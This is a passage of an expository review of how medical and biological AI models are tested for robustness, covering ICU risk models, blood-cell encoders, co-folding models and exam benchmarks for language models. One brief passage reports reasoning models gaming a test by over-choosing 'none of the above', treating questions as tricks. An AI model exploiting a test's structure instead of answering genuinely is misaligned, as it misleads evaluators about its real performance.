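The outlining models' results depended on how they were adapted. Overlap with the correct outline fell by 0.025 on average with full fine-tuning, which updates all the parameters. It fell by 0.048 with LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. A hospital that adapts a model with a method like LoRA should therefore repeat the robustness tests afterwards.

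### Removing measurements from patient records

The equivalent test for patient records is to delete entries. In intensive care, the timing of measurements is informative, as well as their values, because staff check patients they are worried about more often. But the timing also depends on the hospital's practices, which can change when a ward is short of nurses or replaces its monitors.

In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) trained models on 7,762 patients from one institution to predict death in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care. Pike then tested them on later patients from the same institution and on 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals. The models used calculated summaries of each record, not a learned representation. The table gives the AUCs.

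| Information in the model | Same institution, later years | 204 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Latest values | 0.849 | 0.790 |
| Latest values and trends | 0.870 | 0.819 |
| Latest values, trends and measurement patterns | 0.876 | 0.818 |

Trends helped in both places, but measurement patterns (how often and when staff took readings) helped only at the home institution. Models that Pike trained on data from the many hospitals did benefit from these patterns, even when tested at the home institution. Variety in the training data may therefore matter, although the two groups of patients also differ in other ways.

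Pike then removed readings from the records and measured the log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. Lower is better. For models trained on the many hospitals, measurement patterns improved the log loss by 0.004 when records were complete. They worsened it by 0.005 when only a quarter of the readings remained, and by 0.018 when the last 12 hours were missing. Retraining on records with a quarter of the readings restored the benefit, which suggests that the harm came from the mismatch between training and use rather than from the shortage of data itself.

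Deleting readings at random only roughly imitates how data go missing on a busy ward, where staff skip readings for the patients who seem well. But the test needs few resources, and any hospital with past records can run it.

### Holding out whole hospitals

External validation means testing a model on data from places or times not used to develop it. Testers hold out whole centres, periods or patient groups, because a random sample of cases would reflect the same scanners, staff and habits as the development data. Pike's table contains two such tests, and the one that held out only a period gave the more favourable result.

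A team with a single dataset can at least make the test harder. Yajnik and colleagues grouped images by the similarity of their embeddings and held out one group at a time. The average AUC was 0.02 lower than with random splits on one dataset and 0.23 lower on another. The larger drop is partly due to a flaw in that dataset's random splits, which put images from the same patients into both training and test sets.

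Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) audited blood-cell classifiers in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* and showed that a high internal score can be a poor guide to performance on external data. They froze 15 encoders, trained a linear probe on each to recognise five types of white blood cell in one dataset, and tested each probe on three other datasets. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five cell types. The table shows results for five of the encoders.

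| Encoder | Home dataset | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| DinoBloom-S | 0.995 | 0.613 | 0.671 | 0.341 |
| Phikon | 0.995 | 0.448 | 0.410 | 0.265 |
| RedDino | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B (everyday photographs) | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |

Internal scores for all 15 models lay between 0.98 and 0.997, so close together that they gave almost no basis for choosing a model. Sharma and Tapadiva report that scores fell by 34% to 72% on external data, though individual drops in their table range from 29% to 75%. DinoBloom-L ranked first on the internal data and tenth on MLL23.

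The audit also shows how hard it is to find external data. DinoBloom's developers had trained the encoder on all three outside datasets, without the probe's labels, and had left out only the home dataset. This overlap did not obviously help DinoBloom, but a tester has to check for it before calling a dataset external.

External data also no longer provide an independent test once a team uses them to make choices. Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used the vision-language model MedImageInsight to find pneumonia on chest X-rays of adults and children. Changing only the text prompt altered the share of pneumonia cases it found by up to 56%. If a team tried 20 prompts on the external data and reported the best result, that result would partly reflect luck, so the team should fix the prompt beforehand. When labelled examples were scarce, combining several prompts and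 image embeddings outperformed a linear probe by up to 43% for adults and 35% for children on the Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes into account true and false positives and negatives. Separate figures for children are useful because a model trained mostly on adults may be used on children in the emergency department.

### Explaining a fall in performance

A model may score lower on external data because it is fragile or only because the new patients are harder to predict. Testing a simpler model on the same data helps to tell which. *TWICE* (2026) describes a generative model of intensive-care records whose average AUC over 17 prediction tasks fell from 0.830 in its development database to 0.737 in one external database and 0.763 in another. The best conventional model's AUC fell from 0.829 to 0.741 and 0.734 in the same databases. Because both models declined by similar amounts,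 most of the loss probably came from differences between the databases.

Another method, used in *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026), is to hold out each hospital in turn and score the model only on that hospital's patients who resemble those in the development data. If the gap in performance between the development data and the held-out hospital closes, differences between their patients are the likely cause. At one hospital the gap remained pronounced after matching, which suggests a weakness in the model or in how that hospital records its data.

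### Why simulated changes may not predict real ones

Testing a model on software-altered data cannot replace testing it on outside data. In the blood-cell audit, simulated stain changes barely affected DinoBloom, yet its larger versions did badly on MLL23, whose images came from a different scanner. This is a clear counterexample to the optimistic view in *Rethinking Machine Learning Model Evaluation in Pathology* (2022), which cites evidence that models robust to synthetic variation are also robust to natural variation.

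A simulation changes only the factors its author thought to vary. Moving a model to another laboratory also changes the smear thickness, optics, focus, file compression and patient mix, and these changes can interact. Phikon-v2 was among the encoders that best withstood the alterations in Yajnik and colleagues' tests, but on PathoROB's Camelyon tiles its embeddings reflected the hospital far more than the disease.

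A model that fails on a simulated change might also cope with the real one. Software that recolours a slide, for example, may render blood or dead tissue unrealistically, as Schoenpflug and colleagues acknowledge. Passing a simulated test is therefore best treated as a minimum requirement, and failing one as a reason to collect real examples of that change.

### One success elsewhere

*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* tested models from three Dutch hospitals on one another's patients. The table shows the AUCs, with one column for each hospital's patients.

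| Model from | Maasstad | OLVG | Amsterdam UMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maasstad | 0.709 | 0.689 | 0.697 |
| OLVG | 0.705 | 0.740 | 0.705 |
| Amsterdam UMC | 0.692 | 0.710 | 0.765 |

Testing a model on only one external dataset can miss weaker performance on others. OLVG's model was almost as good as the local model at Maasstad, but 0.06 worse than the local model at Amsterdam UMC. A model can also transfer well from one hospital to another without the reverse being true, as Maasstad's model was 0.05 worse than the local model at OLVG. On blood-cell images, DinoBloom-L had the best score of all 15 encoders on Matek but ranked tenth on MLL23.

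Success at several sites is better evidence than success at one. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found AUCs of 0.906 to 0.960 for the model Sepsis Watch at four sites in a community health system. A widely used competitor, the Epic Sepsis Model, averaged an AUC of only 0.65 in a review of external validations reported by TechTarget. These results are not directly comparable, because studies define sepsis and time their predictions differently. The study supports the claim that Sepsis Watch works well at those four sites and gives reasonable hope that it will at similar ones. A hospital with different patients or record-keeping still needs to test the model locally before using it.

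### Errors at the threshold, calibration and the worst group

In use, a tool raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold, and AUC does not show how well it performs at that threshold. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, compared ten models on 12 datasets from six countries. They set each threshold so that the model found 95% of cases, then measured how many healthy patients it cleared. The best models cleared only 37%, and about four in five of their alarms were false. Most models did worse on hospital data they could not have seen in training than on public benchmarks. Even these figures may overstate how well the models would perform in practice, because the researchers used the correct answers to set a separate threshold for each dataset, while a hospital has to fix its threshold in advance.

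Reports of these tests should include both missed cases and false alarms. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, one model's AUC at an outside hospital fell from 0.761 when predicting 48 hours ahead to 0.631 at 72 hours. Its sensitivity rose from 51% to 65%, but its specificity fell from 85% to 53%, so it caught more cases mainly by raising far more alarms.

Calibration can worsen sharply along with accuracy. Sharma and Tapadiva measured the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. The error was 0.004 on the home dataset and averaged 0.35 on the others. With a gap that large, a classifier that reports 90% confidence might be right only 55% of the time. A doctor who used these confidence scores to decide which results to double-check would skip many of the wrong ones.

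The report should also give results for each group of patients and each type of case, and state the worst result. *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models* tested three encoders on CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Models built on them missed 63% to 80% of cases in patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 31% to 41% in those aged 75 to 90. In the blood-cell audit, one version of DinoBloom correctly classified 16% of lymphocytes on MLL23 and misclassified 57% as neutrophils, while DINOv2-B correctly classified 82%. Xu and colleagues found that models cleared an average of 34% of healthy patients for diffuse findings, such as fluid in the lungs, but only 15% for small, localised ones.

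### Forty-five cancers out of 50

Results for small groups are uncertain. Suppose a tool finds 45 of 50 cancers in women under 40. Its observed sensitivity, p, is 90%, and the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions, gives the 95% confidence interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the tool might miss anywhere from 4 to 21 cancers in 100.

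| Cancers found | 95% interval for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% to 100% |
| 450 of 500 | 87% to 92% |

If the specification requires a sensitivity of at least 95%, detecting all 50 cancers in a test set is not enough to show that the model meets it. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of cancers, not the number of patients. If one woman in 200 has cancer, a test needs about 10,000 women to include 50 cases.

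Small groups can also produce false alarms. Suppose the tool's true detection rate is 90% in every group, and the tester examines 20 groups with 10 cancers each. There is about a 77% chance that the tool will find 7 or fewer of the 10 cancers in at least one group by luck. The tester should name the important groups in advance, report an interval for each, and collect more cases from any group with weak results. If a group's interval is wide, the tester has reason to withhold the claim of safety for that group, even when the observed score is good.

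Published external tests are sometimes very small. *A long short-term memory network with SHAP interpretability* validated a model for delirium in intensive care on 70 outside patients, 22 of whom developed it. If a model caught 20 of those 22, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would be about 72% to 97%. The paper considers the test a sound check of whether the model generalises because the two hospitals' patients did not differ significantly. But with only 70 outside patients, real differences can fail to reach significance. For example, 31% of the original patients had diabetes, against 44% of the new ones, with a P value of 0.07. And if the two groups were alike, the test would provide little evidence of how the model performs on different kinds of patients.

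## Testing models of cells and molecules used in research

A hospital can check a diagnostic model against patients whose diagnosis it already knows, but a laboratory mostly wants to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done, such as what a cell will do if two of its genes are switched on together, or where a new molecule will attach to a protein. Testers therefore hide some finished experiments from the model and have it predict the results. This only works if those experiments are new to the model, and much of the test data comes from the same public archives that foundation models learn from, so a model may have already seen the answers in training. The final check on a prediction is to run the experiment, but a laboratory may never run one that the model ranks too low.

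### Adding two single effects

A tester should first find out how well a rule with no biological knowledge performs. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) makes this comparison for models that predict the effects of perturbations, which are deliberate changes to a cell such as switching on a gene. The researchers used data from an existing experiment in which biologists had switched on 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes in a line of leukaemia cells. They gave seven deep learning models, five of them foundation models, the results for all 100 single genes and half of the pairs, then tested the models on the other 62 pairs. They repeated the test with five random splits of the pairs.

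The rule they compared the models with adds the two single effects:

ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Here y is the activity of a measured gene on a logarithmic scale. The table shows an invented example with two measured genes.

| | Control | A on | B on | Predicted for both | Observed for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene 1 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Gene 2 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

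The error is the distance between prediction and observation, √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. Predicting no change from the control would give an error of √(1.4² + 0.7²), or about 1.57.

By this measure, across the 1,000 most active genes, all seven models had substantially larger errors than the sum, although the sum used no data on pairs.

Biologists often study pairs of perturbations to find interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. Addition can never predict an interaction. The full dataset contained 5,035 interactions out of a possible 124,000, but the deep models were no better at finding them than a rule that always predicted no change. For most genes, the predictions of three of the models did not vary with the perturbation.

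Some of the models can also predict the effect of perturbing a gene absent from the perturbation data, but none consistently did this better than simply predicting the average of all the training perturbations. The best method was a linear model that had learned about the perturbed genes from the same kind of experiment in another cell line. Pretraining on atlases of unperturbed cells improved predictions only slightly.

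The study covers only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines. Although the models' developers were asked to review the code, some of the gap still came from how the models were run in the study. *A unified framework enables accessible deployment and comprehensive benchmarking* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on pairs after correcting details that can cause overfitting. Five models then did about as well as addition, and none did better.

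### Recognising cell types

Most single-cell foundation models are designed to represent any cell so that similar cells end up close together. Biologists exploring new tissue often have no labels for further training, so they need the representation to work without it, or "zero-shot". *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested two popular models, scGPT and Geneformer, this way on five datasets. Neither model separated the known cell types as well as a simple method that kept only the 2,000 genes whose activity varied most. Two established methods, Harmony and scVI, also did better than the models on most datasets, though the researchers had first fitted these methods to each dataset.

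Batch effects were part of the problem. In pancreas data from five sources, Geneformer's representations grouped cells mainly by experiment. Across the datasets, batch explained more of the variation in its representations than in the original measurements.

Leakage makes some of the results hard to interpret. Two of the test datasets were in scGPT's training data, including those on which it beat Harmony or scVI at merging batches, so these results don't show whether it would do as well on new data. At separating cell types, however, neither model did consistently better on datasets it had already seen, so whether a dataset was in the training data doesn't explain the poor results.

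Results for newer models are mixed. *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks* (Souza and Mehta, 2026) compared linear methods with several foundation models, including the more recent TranscriptFormer. One task was to label testis cells in one mammal using labelled cells from another. The linear method ranks the genes within each cell and compares the result with an average profile for each cell type. Its mean macro-F1 was 0.679, against 0.639 for Geneformer, the best foundation model, and 0.515 for TranscriptFormer. On human cells from 26 tissues, a slightly longer linear pipeline scored 0.887 and TranscriptFormer 0.911. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, but TranscriptFormer's lead of 0.024 is small for a model that needs far more computing power.

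Foundation models do help when labels are very scarce. Hou and colleagues gave 13 models one or five labelled cells for each of five cell types, using datasets published after all the models to limit leakage. With one labelled cell per type, a classifier that used the raw gene measurements was right 54% of the time, and many of the models did better. With five, the same classifier was right 88% of the time, and only some of the models kept a modest lead. Such a model could therefore help a biologist who has found a single example of a rare cell, but may not be needed if they can label a few more. In tumour tissue, though, most models still had an advantage with five labels per region.

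Further training can also change the ranking. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, in their review of single-cell methods, cite a comparison in which scGPT was among the three best methods for merging batches after training for that task but performed very poorly without it. Chen, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics*, compared six models and found that none was best overall. A laboratory should therefore compare models on its own kind of tissue and include a simple method in the comparison.

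### The dispute over metrics

In *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025), Miller and colleagues argue that the negative results on perturbations come largely from flawed metrics.

Many perturbations disturb a cell in similar ways, for instance by slowing its growth. Suppose the change in each gene is c + s, where c is common to all perturbations and s is specific to one. A model that always predicts the average response predicts only c. If c and s are uncorrelated across genes, the correlation between this prediction and the true change is

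√(Var(c) / (Var(c) + Var(s)))

If the part of the change common to all perturbations accounts for 80% of the variance, a model that predicts only that part has a correlation of √0.8, or 0.89, even though it predicts the same change for every perturbation. Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell removes the common part, so the same model predicts zero for every gene and gets no credit.

*Diversity by Design* (2025), by Mejia and colleagues, recommends this change of reference. It also recommends giving more weight to the genes that respond most and comparing each score with a floor and a ceiling. The ceiling comes from repeating the same experiment. Under these rules, the average falls to the bottom of the scale and models that capture specific effects rise. According to *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026), Miller and colleagues found support for this across 14 datasets and 13 metrics.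 Huber, who co-wrote the original negative study, lists the same flaw in slides for a 2025 workshop at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL).

The reply is convincing about the average, but it does not explain how well addition performs. The sum of two single effects differs for every pair, so the common response alone cannot account for its score. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also got the same ranking with several other measures and sets of genes. Deep models may well beat the average at predicting the effects of unseen single genes but still fail to beat addition at predicting the effects of pairs.

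New results need checking for the same flaw. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports that the training average scored 0.267 on a measure of perturbation effects, compared with 0.076 and 0.103 for two versions of the deep model GEARS. If the reference were the average perturbed cell, the training average could hardly score that high, so this measure probably still gives credit for the common response. The paper's more useful figure is 0.592, the score from using the true results to pick the most similar training perturbations. This is well above the training average's score, so the training data contain useful information that the models are not finding.

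The choice of test cases matters as much as the metric. *Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, calls the debate ill-posed because benchmarks mix easy and hard perturbations. Across nine datasets, simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the cases, so an average over all cases is a poor measure of performance on the harder ones. Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a rule that gives each gene its most common response in the training data in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*. The rule was right 62% to 80% of the time on curated benchmarks, but its accuracy fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

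Laboratories usually test only the top-ranked perturbations, so *Gradient-aware modeling advances AI-driven prediction of genetic perturbation effects* (Zhu and Jerby, 2025) proposes scoring models on how well they rank perturbations. It also reports that common metrics substantially overestimate performance. The paper's own model, GARM, outperformed GEARS and scGPT, but tests by a model's developers need to be repeated independently.

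Simple baselines are just as useful outside gene activity. For microscope images, *Deep Learning for BioImaging* (2026) recommends comparing models with a simple cell count. If a drug kills cells, a model could recognise its effect from the empty space without learning anything about the cells that survive. *AI for Biologists* (2026), a review, cites similar results for some kinds of protein design and for combining several types of molecular data, where foundation models had no consistent advantage.

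### Destroying the binding site

Models of molecules allow a different kind of test because physics often determines how a prediction should change when the input changes. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the position of the drug, or ligand, together. AlphaFold 3, the best known, placed the ligand within 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of its true position for about 81% of complexes on a standard benchmark, compared with 38% for the previous best method.

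In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested whether co-folding models respond when the binding pocket is removed. They used three different ways to replace every amino acid whose side chain touched the ligand. They began with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule cells use for energy, and ran physical simulations to check what should happen.

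| Change to the 11 amino acids around ATP | Probability that ATP stays bound in the simulation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.61 |
| All become glycine, which has almost no side chain | 0.42 |
| All become phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0.00 |
| Each becomes an amino acid with very different properties | 0.00 |

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all left ATP in roughly its original place in CDK2 after the change to glycine. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, two of the models still put ATP entirely inside it and the other two kept it nearby. Some predictions had overlapping atoms. Because CDK2 was in the models' training data, the researchers repeated the test with MEK1, a protein complex that was not. Three of the four models again kept the ligand almost where it had been, and the fourth had never placed it correctly.

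Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein–ligand complexes after applying the three changes to them. After each change, the model still placed the ligand in the same position in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80, the ligand was in its original position in 78% of the unaltered complexes and in 42% to 52% of the altered ones. A high confidence score therefore did not guarantee that the pocket could hold the ligand.

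The glycine results are weaker evidence than the other two, because the simulation suggests that ATP would often stay bound without the side chains. The researchers also simulated only their individual examples, not all 285 complexes. But AlphaFold 3 also failed the phenylalanine test, in which the filled pocket leaves no room for a ligand.

Changing the ligand gave more mixed results. Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to glucose one at a time, which makes it bulkier and less able to form hydrogen bonds. In their simulation, the probability of binding fell from 0.91 to 0.81 after one methyl group and to 0.06 after two. AlphaFold 3 moved the glucose out of the binding site gradually. Chai-1 moved it out after the first methyl group, which they count as the expected response, although their simulation suggests this was too early.

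A likely cause is that most co-folding models look up related proteins and known structures before predicting. Changing 11 amino acids out of a few hundred barely affects that search, so the model gets nearly the same information as before and gives nearly the same answer. This would also concern a laboratory studying mutations that stop a drug from binding, although real mutations usually change far fewer amino acids at once.

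### New ligands in a familiar pocket

The same kind of model can do well on the work drug designers do most often. A team developing antiviral drugs had unpublished X-ray structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1, a protein of the virus that causes COVID-19. None was available when the models were trained, and 489 were clear enough for a fair comparison. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 each placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 ångströms of their true positions, and a newer model, Boltz-2, placed 53%. DOCK3.7, a conventional program that uses approximate physics to fit ligands into a fixed protein structure, placed 40%. Accuracy hardly depended on how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data.

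The pocket itself was not new to the model, however, because public databases already held many structures of Mac1 with other ligands. AlphaFold 3 also missed a change in the protein's shape in all 20 structures where a loop had swung open, yet it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein wrong. This fits the results on destroyed pockets, because a model that has learned where ligands sit in a particular pocket will place most new ligands correctly but will still put them there when the pocket is gone.

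The team also tried the harder task of distinguishing molecules that bind from those that do not. It used three other proteins for which laboratories had already tested hundreds of candidates proposed by docking programs. The table gives the AUCs.

| Protein | DOCK3.7 | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
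| Dopamine D4 receptor | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score predicted binding at close to chance level on two of the three. Its developers did not design the score for that purpose, and docking had an advantage because it had been used to choose the candidates. Even so, a laboratory that used the score to shorten its list would discard many good molecules. The models look more useful for improving a known drug candidate than for finding the first one.

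### When a newer version has seen the answers

When laboratories check whether an updated model fixes an old weakness, leakage between training and test data can make the improvement look larger than it is. Zhang, Friesner and colleagues (2026), in *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*, tested Boltz-1x on 253 complexes of ligands with G protein-coupled receptors, a large class of drug targets, using receptors from families absent from the model's training data. The model predicted the main body of the receptors well, but its top-ranked ligand position was within 2.5 ångströms of the true position for only 37% of the complexes.

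During the study, Boltz-2 came out and the team ran the whole test again. Accuracy improved, but mostly on the 73 complexes that had been added to the training data. On the other 180, the two versions did not differ significantly. Overall scores alone would therefore have overstated Boltz-2's improvement on complexes it had not seen. Each new release needs a new check of the training dates and separate scores for the cases that are still new.

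Confidence scores were more useful here than in the tests with destroyed pockets. When the model's score for the fit between protein and ligand exceeded 0.95, the ligand's predicted position was correct more than 75% of the time. The score was always below 0.80 when the model put a ligand in the wrong pocket. This may be because real receptors resemble the training data much more than pockets full of phenylalanine do.

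Zhang and colleagues recommend refining the predictions with physics-based software, which corrected 45 of the 84 cases where the model predicted the right area but the wrong position. Most of the team work for Schrödinger, which sells that software, so an independent test of the refinement would be valuable. The finding about Boltz-2 does not depend on the company's products.

### Small errors in the data

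Laboratory data also contain ordinary errors. A structure file may lack a flexible loop that the experiment could not resolve, or have atoms slightly out of place. Duan and Zhang imitated such errors in *Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust*, the 2026 study of 11 biological models mentioned earlier. They also varied choices that users make when preparing data, such as how close two amino acids must be for the software to treat them as connected.

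GearNet, a model that predicts what an enzyme does from its structure, lost 6% to 15% of its accuracy when researchers shifted atoms or deleted parts of the protein. The accuracy of BLAST, a much older program that looks for similar sequences, hardly changed. The comparison slightly favors BLAST, which does not use the positions of atoms and so is unaffected when they shift. That also makes it useful to run alongside GearNet. In the worst case, changing about 1% of GearNet's network of connections cut its score from 0.7 to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

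Different models failed on different errors. Misnamed amino acids made the performance of ESM3, which relies heavily on the sequence, collapse, while ProNet, which relies on the structure, stayed stable. Both failed when the atoms were moved far enough. A laboratory should therefore test models on the errors that its own instruments and software produce, because a model that handles one kind of error well may still fail on another.

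The models for cryo-electron microscopy held up much better. The table shows the resolution in ångströms (lower is better) that one of them, CryoDRGN, achieved.

| Change to the images | Mild (level 1) | Moderate (level 3) | Severe (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case pixel changes | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Rotation | 3.50 | 3.73 | 4.57 |
| Blur | 3.50 | 3.50 | 8.61 |
| Shifted position | 3.50 | 7.20 | 64.66 |

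Duan and Zhang suggest that errors in individual images average out because the model combines many images into one structure. That would explain why the model withstood even changes designed to do the most damage. However, strongly shifted images ruined the reconstruction, and the cryo-EM test used only one dataset.

Errors can grow when laboratories chain models together. In one antibody-design example, one model generated sequences, AlphaFold 3 predicted their structures, and Rosetta estimated how strongly they would bind. AlphaFold 3's confidence scores were high and consistent, but the binding estimates varied enormously. The researchers had no laboratory measurements to show which estimates were right.

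### Letting an experiment decide

A laboratory can compare a model with a simple baseline by testing the top choices of both, without telling the people who score the results which list each choice came from. Suppose 12 of the model's 20 choices are real effects, compared with 6 of the baseline's 20. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. With 40 choices from each list and the same success rates, this probability falls to about 1%. A laboratory that can't afford 40 experiments per list can still run the smaller comparison, but it should treat the result as provisional and add later experiments to it.

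## Testing models that read and write clinical text

Checking a language model's medical advice takes a doctor's time, so developers have relied heavily on examination questions, which come with an answer key. Models now do extremely well on these. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports results on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 Japanese national medical examinations. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97.2% right, and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 were all within two percentage points. These scores are good evidence that the models know a lot of medicine, but weak evidence of how well they handle questions in a different form.

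### What an examination score leaves out

Past exam papers circulate online, so a model may have seen the questions in training. If it has memorised the answers to 30% of a test and gets 80% of the rest right, it scores 86%, and nobody can tell from the score how much came from memory. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* by having doctors write ten new cases.

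Providing answer options also raises models' scores considerably. *From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve models on 2,576 medical examination questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with the options to 50.9% without them. Guessing blindly among four options whenever they did not know the answer would have brought the models to only about 63%, so the options added roughly another 19 points. Some of that gain is legitimate, since people also find it easier to recognise an answer than to recall it. But the options also made the gap between small and large models look smaller than it was.

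Even the wording of the answer options can help a model choose the right one. *MedQA-MM* (2026), an audit of six collections of medical questions with images, found that making the options similar in length lowered accuracy by 6.6 points across 306 questions.

A model can also answer correctly with faulty medical reasoning. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), open models had to give a reason for accepting or rejecting each option in 108 questions from the Spanish residency examination. Between 13% (Gemma-3-27B) and 38% (Qwen3-8B) of correct answers included a wrong reason for rejecting another option. The models' confidence was no lower for these answers than for the soundly reasoned ones.

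Finally, an examination question contains the facts needed to answer it. A patient may not know which facts matter.

### One headache, five versions

Suppose a tester starts with a short case. A 34-year-old woman has a severe headache that reached full strength within a minute. Should she (A) go to an emergency department now, (B) see her doctor this week, (C) take her usual painkillers and rest, or (D) have her eyes tested? The answer is A, because a sudden severe headache can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. The tester then makes four altered versions of this case.

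| Test | Altered version | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Reword it and add typing errors | "rly bad hedache, 0 to 100 in under a min, F 34" | Still A |
| Change a decisive fact | The headache built up over a day, exactly like the migraines she has had for years | C |
| Remove the correct option | Option A becomes "none of these" | "None of these", ideally with advice to seek emergency care |
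| Add irrelevant details | She works in a bakery and her sister is getting married in June | Still A |

A model that sends everybody to the emergency department passes the first and last tests and fails the second. If a report included only changes that should not affect the answer, this model would appear perfectly robust. A doctor should also check each altered version, because a careless rewording could drop "in under a min", the fact that makes the case an emergency.

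The tester should count how often the model gets both the original and the altered version of a text right. A model that is right on 90 of 100 originals and 85 of 100 altered versions may be right on both in as few as 75 cases. Running the original several times also helps, since many models give varying answers to identical text.

Small differences in wording matter outside the laboratory. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two people described the same kind of brain bleed to a chatbot in very similar messages. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Irrelevant details also caused problems. In one conversation, the model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the case.

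When a test removes the correct option from a multiple-choice question, it needs a control, because a low score could simply mean that the model never knew the answers. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) replaces the correct option with "none of the above" in 2,382 medical questions, leaves the other options unchanged, and reports a separate score for the questions that the model originally got right.

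A model can also pass a test where "none of the above" is the correct answer by choosing that option too often. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) used general rather than medical questions, and "none of the above" was correct for 25% of them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, chose it 56% of the time, often because their reasoning treated the question as a trick. The test therefore has to include questions where "none of the above" is available but wrong.

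### Removing or swapping the image

Many medical questions include a picture, and one way to test a model is to remove the picture. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this with six models, using questions from the journals *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. The table shows the accuracy of two of the strongest models before and after each change.

| Change | Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
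|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the image | NEJM | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| Remove the image | *JAMA* | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% |
| Remove the image | 175 from NEJM that need it | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Swap the image so that a different option is correct | 40 from NEJM | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

The first two rows mostly reflect a weakness in the questions, many of which a reader can answer from the text. The third is more worrying because clinicians had agreed that these questions could not be answered without the image, and guessing would score 20%. The models may have memorised some of the questions or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct.

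The instructions told the models to reply only with an option, which encourages guessing. GPT-4o often refused anyway, which was the right response, but its score of 3.4% was the lowest in the test. A hospital running this test should count "there is no image" as correct. Adding an "Unknown" option does not solve the problem by itself. When Gu and colleagues replaced one wrong option with "Unknown", GPT-5's accuracy rose by about 5 points, which suggests that it treated "Unknown" as one more option to rule out.

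Swapping the image is the closest equivalent to changing a decisive fact. Unlike the blurred and distorted pictures in MedFM-Robust, the new image changes the correct answer. A drop of more than 30 points is large, even though the second figure is uncertain by about 15 points either way with only 40 questions. The new images may also have been harder to read, as the researchers acknowledge. Counting how often a model kept its old answer would help to separate the two explanations.

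Their evidence on shuffling the options is much weaker. After the shuffle, GPT-5 got 10 fewer of the 175 questions right without images, but 8 more right with images. Differences of this size in opposite directions could easily be noise.

Better-designed questions reduce the problem but don't remove it. *NeuroQA* (2026), a set of questions about brain MRI scans, balanced the answers and deleted questions whose patterns gave away the answer. Accuracy without the images was still 49.4%, compared with 39.5% for guessing. Clinicians averaged 48.9% on a sample of 100 questions, so a model could match them without using the scans.

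### When members of the public ask

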